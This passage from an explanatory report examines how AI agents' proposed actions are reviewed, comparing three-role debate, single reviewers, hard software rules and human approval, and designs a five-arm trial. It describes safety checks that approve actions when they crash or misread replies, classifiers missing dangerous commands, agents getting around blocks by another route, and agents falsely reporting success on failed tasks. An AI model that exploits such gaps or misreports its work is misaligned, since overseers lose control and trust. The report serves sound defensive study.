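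The other seven are weaker evidence than they look. Wahi includes the placeholder incident, although he says only a human audit caught it. Two more rejections occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the software did, so agents should be told the limits the software enforces. Wahi reports no comparison with a system that lacked the rule, but enforcing it takes almost no computing power, and the software's checks can run before any model reads the edit.

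### The backup deletion under both rules

Suppose the company writes a software rule that any deletion must leave at least one full backup. The file listing then settles the challenger's claim, because it shows that the only full backup is in the folder the agent wants to delete.

Under Wahi's rule, the software rejects the command. The rejection stands even if the defender persuades the judge that another copy probably exists off-site and the risk score falls to 0.1. After the user writes a new full backup to another disk, the listing changes and the command passes the same check. The judge still has to approve it, because the listing doesn't show whether anyone tested the new backup.

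Ali's gate would let the reviewer substitute another action if the listing proved the violation and the substitute met the rule. Suppose the reviewer proposes to keep the full backup and delete only the six incremental backups stored with it. A full backup remains, so the substitute passes. But the 90 newer backups depend on those six, so nobody could restore the recent data. Ali warns that a gate with an incomplete requirement "can preserve the wrong objective very reliably". The rule should have required every remaining backup to have all the earlier ones it depends on. A veto is safer here because the reviewer can block an action without proposing a replacement.

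The two rules also have different defaults when the evidence is inconclusive. Under Ali's gate, an objection that fails the check leaves the agent's proposal in force, so the deletion would run. This default suits tasks in which someone has to choose an option and most proposals are good. Under Wahi's rule, nothing happens without both approvals, which is better when a mistake can't be undone.

Once the company has written this check, it doesn't need a challenger to find the same problem again. The challenger is useful for dangers that no check covers, and the developer can turn its confirmed objections into new checks.

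### When the reviewer fails to answer

If the reviewer crashes, takes too long or returns an unreadable reply, several systems block the action, as Zhang and colleagues' checker does. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for confidential data, does so if its classifier takes more than ten seconds or gives an unclear answer. The reasoning is that a leak is permanent, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. According to Anthropic's guide *permission modes*, Claude Code denies an action if the company's server reviews the session but returns no verdict on that action. The code change *Add guardian approval MVP* made Codex block actions when its reviewer times out, fails to start or returns a malformed reply.

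Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The agent then has less reason to abandon a good plan. Logging the two separately also keeps crashes out of the count of real objections.

Other systems approve the action when review fails. Weng and colleagues found this in an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The check asks a model whether to allow an action, deny it or ask the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action. Two later safeguards would stop the action after an error, but they don't trigger because the check has already turned the error into an approval. In STORM, a system that writes articles, a model decides whether a topic is appropriate. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves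 it.

Weng and colleagues found 146 weaknesses of this general kind in 30 of the 40 systems. They judged only 23 exploitable, often because other code blocked the bad value or nothing important depended on it.

A developer's own review script can have the same fault. Claude Code can run scripts called hooks at set points, such as before a tool call. Anthropic's 2025 documentation specifies that 2 is the only error code that blocks the action, so a script that crashes with a different code lets the command run. Newer versions have a setting that blocks the action instead. The simplest test is to shut the reviewer down, propose a harmless deletion and check whether the file is still there.

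Blocking everything can be dangerous too. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when a check fails but authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping all movement. On the server with the full disk, an equivalent emergency action might be to pause the job that is filling the disk.

### When a person should decide

Software can't settle some questions, such as what the user would have wanted. Wahi gives a similar example from prompt editing, where a numerical limit might come from a published standard or from an optimizer that derived it from three failed test cases. The wording can be identical in both cases, so checking the text can't show where the limit came from. Wahi leaves that decision to the Teacher.

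Software also has trouble ranking harms. One of Wahi's judges failed an agent that had correctly reported an illegal 36-month contract term, because the agent hadn't reported a stray semicolon. Wahi found no mechanical solution to this.

If an action is easy to undo, the judge's opinion may be enough. If it is irreversible, a person could be asked instead, but people often approve without much thought. In an Anthropic test, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers blocked only six of those 116. Having people approve everything the classifier allowed would therefore have caught about 5% of the commands it missed. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also think harder about larger, less frequent questions. Anthropic still advises users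 to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A calculation with invented losses shows how much the person's care matters. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false block, 50 for a missed bad action and 0.05 for asking a person. If the risk score s is calibrated, the expected loss is 50s for allowing the action and 1 − s for blocking it. The expected loss is 0.05 for asking someone who always decides correctly, and 0.05 + 0.2 × 50s for asking someone who approves one in five bad actions.

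| Risk score | Allow | Block | Ask a careful person | Ask a careless person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 15.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 9.05 |

Asking a careful person gives the lowest loss in every row. If the person is careless, blocking gives a lower loss than asking at scores of 0.30 and 0.90, even though most actions scored 0.30 are acceptable. Below a score of 0.001, allowing the action gives a lower loss than asking anyone.

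A specific question, like the protocol's question about other full backups, is probably more likely to get a careful answer than "Allow this command?", because the user can look up a fact but may approve a command by reflex. If she finds an off-site copy, the record should include its location so that the next review can check it. If she doesn't reply, the command should stay blocked.

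## Measuring whether review improves what agents do

If a person or a judge blocks the backup deletion, the disk is still full. The agent might then compress old logs, ask the user for help, give up, or delete something more important. A test that compares the judge's verdicts with labels scores the block as correct in all four cases, so it can't show whether the review left the user better off. A developer can find that out only by letting the agent continue in a copy of the environment and checking how the task ends.

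### How agents react to an objection

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a critic that scores very well on fixed cases. The critic is a small model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. On tasks kept out of its training, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of rating a random example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run. Guessing would give 50%.

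When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per task. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. Another kept the action and added a warning. The table shows the share of tasks completed without the critic and with the first version.

| Agent | HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated housework) |
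|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 12.2% | 5.8% → 6.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 68.7% | 34.4% → 27.8% | 14.7% → 15.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 15.8% |

The same critic barely affected GLM on HotPotQA but lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points. Most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. When the software interrupted Qwen at random moments, as often as the critic would have, Qwen completed 49% of the HotPotQA tasks, compared with 51% in the matching test of the critic. In nearly all the lost tasks, the software interrupted the agent in its first two steps, when it was about to give the right answer. The agent often dropped that answer and started searching instead.

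Whether such a critic helps depends on three rates. Write p for the share of tasks that fail without review, r for the share of those failures that review turns into successes, and d for the share of successes that review turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen had p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The break-even point is 0.56 / 0.68 = 0.82, so the critic should help a little, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best version did add 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot like this before anyone switches a critic on. But an agent that nearly always fails gives a pilot few successes to spoil. The published figures fit 16 successes in 150 runs, 9 of them spoiled, so the value of d is very rough.

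This critic gave only a warning. A challenger's specific objection might be easier for an agent to use, but it might also be more disruptive. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to go with each warning, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Agents also differ in how readily they accept feedback. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), a study of data cleaning, Claude accepted 95.3% of its critic's feedback and Qwen3 about 60%. With a critic that could run code on the data, Claude scored 0.817, barely above the 0.814 it scored alone. When Claude also had to reject any feedback that didn't cite specific evidence from the data, it scored 0.867. So an agent's instructions for handling objections can matter as much as the objections, and a fair trial has to keep those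 instructions the same for every kind of review.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model search results to help it answer questions. Its F1 score was 44.8 with the correct results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with shuffled ones. Search results aren't reviews, but a poor reviewer could also make an agent do worse than it would with no review. A trial that compares only different kinds of review would not detect this.

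### Reviewing each tool call on a coin flip

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Ayush Sawarni, Wenqian Xing and colleagues at Stanford University directly measured the effect of reviewing agents' tool calls. Each time an agent proposed a call, the software either reviewed it or ran it immediately, at random and with equal probability. The agent then continued the task, and the researchers recorded the outcome.

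Developers usually review the calls that look risky, so tasks with reviewed calls would fail more often even if review helped. Deciding by coin flip which calls to review makes the reviewed and unreviewed calls alike on average, so any systematic difference in how their tasks end is due to review.

The simplest estimate is the success rate after reviewed calls minus the success rate after unreviewed ones. The researchers used a more precise version. For each call, let A be 1 if the software reviewed it and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A model fitted to other runs predicts the chance of success with review (m₁) and without it (m₀). With a fair coin, the estimated effect is the average over all calls of

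D = m₁ − m₀ + 2A(Y − m₁) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m₀)

The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the rest corrects the prediction using what happened. Suppose m₁ is 0.70 and m₀ is 0.60. A reviewed call gives D = 0.10 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.70 if its task succeeds and 0.10 − 2 × 0.70 = −1.30 if it fails. A single value of D means little, but the average is right even when the predictions are poor, because the probability of review is known exactly. Better predictions only reduce the noise in that average.

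The first test was τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles orders for simulated customers under a shop's rules. The researchers collected 2,280 runs for each of two small agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer was a single stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which read the rules and the conversation but couldn't query the shop's database. It could approve a tool call, replace it, or ask the customer a question.

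For GPT-5 nano, the weaker agent, reviewing calls raised task success, whether the calls read data or changed it. Among calls that changed data, the evidence was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had an average effect near zero, though reviewing requests for a customer's account details appeared to help.

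The second test was ToolSandbox, where an agent operates a simulated phone. Its score includes partial credit, so a one-point gain does not necessarily mean one more completed task per hundred. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the "time and calculations" group added 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within this group, reviewing a call that builds a timestamp from a date and time added 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

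The 95% intervals aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons. ToolSandbox alone had 49 groups of calls. If review had no effect on any of them, about two or three of the intervals would still exclude zero by chance. The timestamp result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, but a strict correction for 49 comparisons would require one below about 0.001. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat such results as suggestions for a new trial with the tools chosen in advance.

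These effects were also measured while later calls still had a one-in-two chance of review. A developer needs to know what happens under a fixed rule, such as reviewing every cancellation and nothing else. For GPT-5 nano in the shop, the researchers tested nine such rules, running each 456 times. All nine had higher estimated success than no review, and the results broadly matched predictions from the coin-flip data.

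This is good evidence that reviewing proposed actions can improve what an agent does, but it concerns task success more than safety. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, was much stronger than the agents and could replace a call with its own, so some of the gain may come from it doing part of the work. A frontier agent reviewed by an equally strong model might gain much less.

### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have compared three-role review of agents' proposed actions with a single reviewer given the same amount of computation. Of the closest experiments, Sawarni and colleagues' had no challenger or defender. Qiu and Gill compared a reviewer and critic with a single reviewer, but they tested this on code, and the pair got more rounds of correction than the single reviewer. Lin and colleagues used all three roles, but to grade finished chatbot responses rather than proposed actions.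 Elasky and colleagues' five pairings of models also judged finished answers.

Comparisons at equal computing budgets have been unfavorable to debate on question answering. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which appears to be the 23-model comparison that PACE attributes to Ferreira and colleagues, had three agents debate for three rounds. They beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks, and the debates corrected more answers than they spoiled, mostly in the first exchange. But debate did no better than a majority vote among nine independent answers, which used the same budget.

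Making two budgets equal is surprisingly difficult. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers. According to *PACE*, debate led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, where reasoning was often cut off. Single agents led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

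Text outside the allowance may partly explain the lead at 100 tokens. On one benchmark, a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored 46.2% with this allowance, compared with 33.3% for a single agent, but the chain also wrote 527 visible words per question and the single agent only 138. The model's reported token counts were unreliable, so Tran and Kiela matched the budgets they had requested. A safer approach for a review trial is to count everything the provider charges for, including the transcript that each role rereads, and to report the money spent and the time taken in seconds as well.

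### A trial with five arms

The following trial would fill the gap for one agent and one set of tasks. Each arm is a different way of handling the agent's proposed actions.

| Arm | Who reads a proposed action | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nobody | Shows whether any review helps |
| One reviewer | One model, one reading | Shows what the cheap option achieves |
| One reviewer, same token budget | One model, with as many tokens as three-role review uses | Shows what extra computation achieves without opposing roles |
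| Critique plus judge | A challenger and a judge | Shows what an objection adds |
| Full three-role review | A challenger, a defender and a judge | Shows what the defender and the replies add |

The reviewer with the larger budget could, for example, reason for longer or score the action several times in separate sessions and average the scores. The developer should try both on practice cases and keep the better one, since a weak version would make three-role review look better than it is. The reviewer's prompt should also ask for the best argument on each side. In Ta and colleagues' customer service tests, sending calls back with feedback raised success from 48.7% to 55.8%. Success reached 53.8% when the agent instead wrote five versions of each call and a second model picked the best, so much of the gain was available without feedback.

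Comparing critique plus judge with full three-role review isolates the defender's effect if the challenger and judge stay the same. This comparison is worth an extra arm because a defender can greatly change the errors. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tested a defence lawyer in a system that predicts court verdicts. Without the lawyer, the system's rate of false guilty verdicts rose from 23.2% to 38.8%. But when the researchers removed the rules that kept the debate tied to the case, the lawyer argued for innocence regardless and the system acquitted too many people. In action review, the equivalent effects of adding a defender would be fewer false blocks in the first case and more missed bad actions in the second.

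Everything else should be the same in every arm, including the agent, the judge's model, the record the judge reads, and what happens after a block. If three-role review can replace an action while the single reviewer can only veto it, the trial measures the effect of that extra authority as well as the effect of debate.

The trial has two stages:

1. The developer saves a set of proposed actions with the history before each one, and every reviewing arm judges the same set. This is cheap and gives precise error rates.
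2. The agent attempts complete tasks under each arm. Every attempt starts from an identical copy of the environment, and the agent attempts each task several times per arm.

The second stage assigns each whole attempt to one arm instead of randomizing at each call. If the arm could change between calls, an agent might abandon a good plan after an objection from one kind of review, and the failure would partly count against another kind that handled a later call. Once a developer has chosen a review method, randomizing at each call is better for finding out which actions benefit from review.

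Software should score the attempts by checking the state of the environment, not by reading the agent's report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer service runs and found that agents often claimed success when the records showed failure. This happened in 45–48% of failures in some settings and 3% in another, and model judges were poor at detecting the false claims. For the backup task, a program could restore the most recent backup, compare the files with the originals and measure the free space.

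Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, so the developer should name the main one before seeing any results. The natural choice is to compare full three-role review with the single reviewer given the same token budget.

### Decisions fixed and spoiled

In the first stage, both kinds of review judge the same actions, so the informative cases are those where one is right and the other is wrong. These counts are invented.

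| | Three-role review right | Three-role review wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer right | 420 | 12 (spoiled) |
| One reviewer wrong | 30 (fixed) | 38 |

Three-role review fixes 30 decisions and spoils 12. If the two methods were equally good, a disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

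A value this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). Accuracy rises from 86.4% to 90.0%, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.1 to 6.1 points. Comparing the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of 500 actions would give a p-value of about 0.08, which might lead someone to dismiss a real improvement.

The test treats all mistakes alike, so the counts need to be split by type of mistake. Suppose the 30 fixed decisions are 26 false blocks removed and 4 bad actions newly caught, while the 12 spoiled ones are 3 new false blocks and 9 newly missed bad actions. Three-role review then makes 23 fewer false blocks but misses 5 more bad actions. If a missed bad action does more than 4.6 times the harm of a false block, three-role review is the worse method despite its higher accuracy and convincing p-value.

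Results on complete tasks are noisier because the agent itself behaves differently each time. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing every task, two sets of attempts without review will have different outcomes on about 48% of tasks. In 500 tasks, about 120 would appear fixed and 120 spoiled even though nothing had changed. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly notes that when a coding agent retries after an alarm, it may succeed only because the first attempt was unlucky. The paper recommends comparing responses to an alarm at equal numbers of attempts.

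This noise can hide a real effect. A net gain of 18 tasks gave a χ² of 7.7 when only 42 cases differed, but with 129 fixed and 111 spoiled the same gain gives

χ² = (129 − 111)² / (129 + 111) = 1.35

which is well within chance. Repeating every task several times and comparing the average success rate per task reduces the noise. McNemar's test no longer applies to the separate attempts, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. A paired comparison of the task averages does. Running the no-review arm twice also shows how many tasks change without any review.

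### Planting bad actions and reweighting

When bad actions are rare, an ordinary sample contains too few to compare the arms. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which a model judge made 367 decisions about tool calls. Only one call was part of an attack, and the judge missed it. The judge also wrongly blocked 6% of the legitimate calls. Such a test gives some evidence about false blocks but almost none about recall. If 1% of actions are bad, a developer would need to label about 20,000 ordinary actions to find 200 bad ones.

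It is more practical to plant them. In the first stage, the developer can add known bad actions to the saved set. In the second, it is better to plant the danger and let the agent choose what to do, for example by giving it a full disk and an old folder that holds the only full backup. The agent may choose not to delete the folder even without review, and the no-review arm shows how often that happens.

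Bad actions are more common in a planted set than in real use, so the developer has to reweight the results to the real rate. Suppose a set contains 200 bad actions and 800 acceptable ones, and three-role review stops 170 of the bad actions and 32 of the acceptable ones. At the same rates, in 10,000 real actions of which 1% are bad, the review would stop 85 bad actions and 396 acceptable ones, so its precision would fall from 84% to 18%.

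The developer can estimate how often the agent really makes mistakes by labelling a random sample of its actions. The weights in the average should also reflect the types of action involved in those mistakes. If half the planted cases are deletions but most of the agent's real mistakes involve passwords, the average will not measure how well review works on the mistakes the agent actually makes.

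The test also needs many acceptable cases, because each one represents many real actions. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested groups of models on 50 records of agents' work, half of them with a hidden malicious goal. The groups flagged none of the 25 harmless records, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%. At that rate, a reviewer would wrongly block more than 1,000 of every 10,000 acceptable actions.

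Before comparing recall, the developer should set each arm's blocking threshold on separate practice cases so that every arm wrongly blocks about the same share of acceptable actions. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* argues that a comparison at the judges' default thresholds mostly measures where those thresholds are set.

### The cost of each extra bad action prevented

The next table uses invented results for the same planted set. Every reviewing arm wrongly blocks 4% of acceptable actions, and 1% of real actions are bad.

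| Arm | Planted bad actions stopped, of 200 | Bad actions stopped per 10,000 real actions | Computing cost per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| One reviewer | 150 | 75 | $20 |
| One reviewer, same token budget | 164 | 82 | $100 |
| Critique plus judge | 168 | 84 | $60 |
| Full three-role review | 170 | 85 | $100 |

For now, assume that stopping a bad action prevents its harm. The cost of each extra bad action prevented is the difference in cost between two arms divided by the difference in bad actions stopped. Moving from one reviewer to full three-role review costs

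($100 − $20) / (85 − 75) = $8 per extra bad action prevented

Adding only the critique costs $40 and stops 9 more bad actions, or about $4.40 each. Adding the defender and the replies costs another $40 and stops one more. A developer who looked only at the average of $8 per bad action stopped might pay for the defender without noticing how little it contributed.

Three-role review has an even smaller advantage when budgets are equal, stopping only 3 more bad actions per 10,000 than a single model. Spending more on a single model achieves most of the same improvement over one reviewer.

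These costs are also uncertain. Suppose that, among the 200 planted bad actions, three-role review catches 26 that one reviewer missed and misses 6 that one reviewer caught. The 95% interval for the net gain of 20 is about 9 to 31, so each extra bad action prevented could cost from about $5 to $17. The defender's measured contribution is a net difference of two planted cases, which is far too few to show that it has any effect. If the real rate of bad actions were 0.5% instead of 1%, every cost per prevented action would double.

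Even $40 of computing is trivial next to the loss of a company's only full backup, so computing cost will rarely be a reason to skip three-role review for irreversible actions, but delay might be. If three-role review takes 20 seconds longer than a single reviewer, 10,000 actions involve about 56 extra hours of waiting, or 5.6 hours for each of the 10 extra bad actions stopped. That delay is a good reason to reserve three-role review for actions that nobody can undo.

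However, an agent may still reach the same result by another route after its action is blocked. If this happens after 10% of correct blocks, three-role review prevents 76.5 bad outcomes per 10,000 actions, not 85. If it happens after only 2% of a single reviewer's correct blocks, that reviewer prevents 73.5, and the advantage of three-role review shrinks from 10 to 3. Each extra bad outcome prevented then costs about $27. Only the second stage of the trial, in which the agent continues after the verdict, can show how often agents get around blocks.
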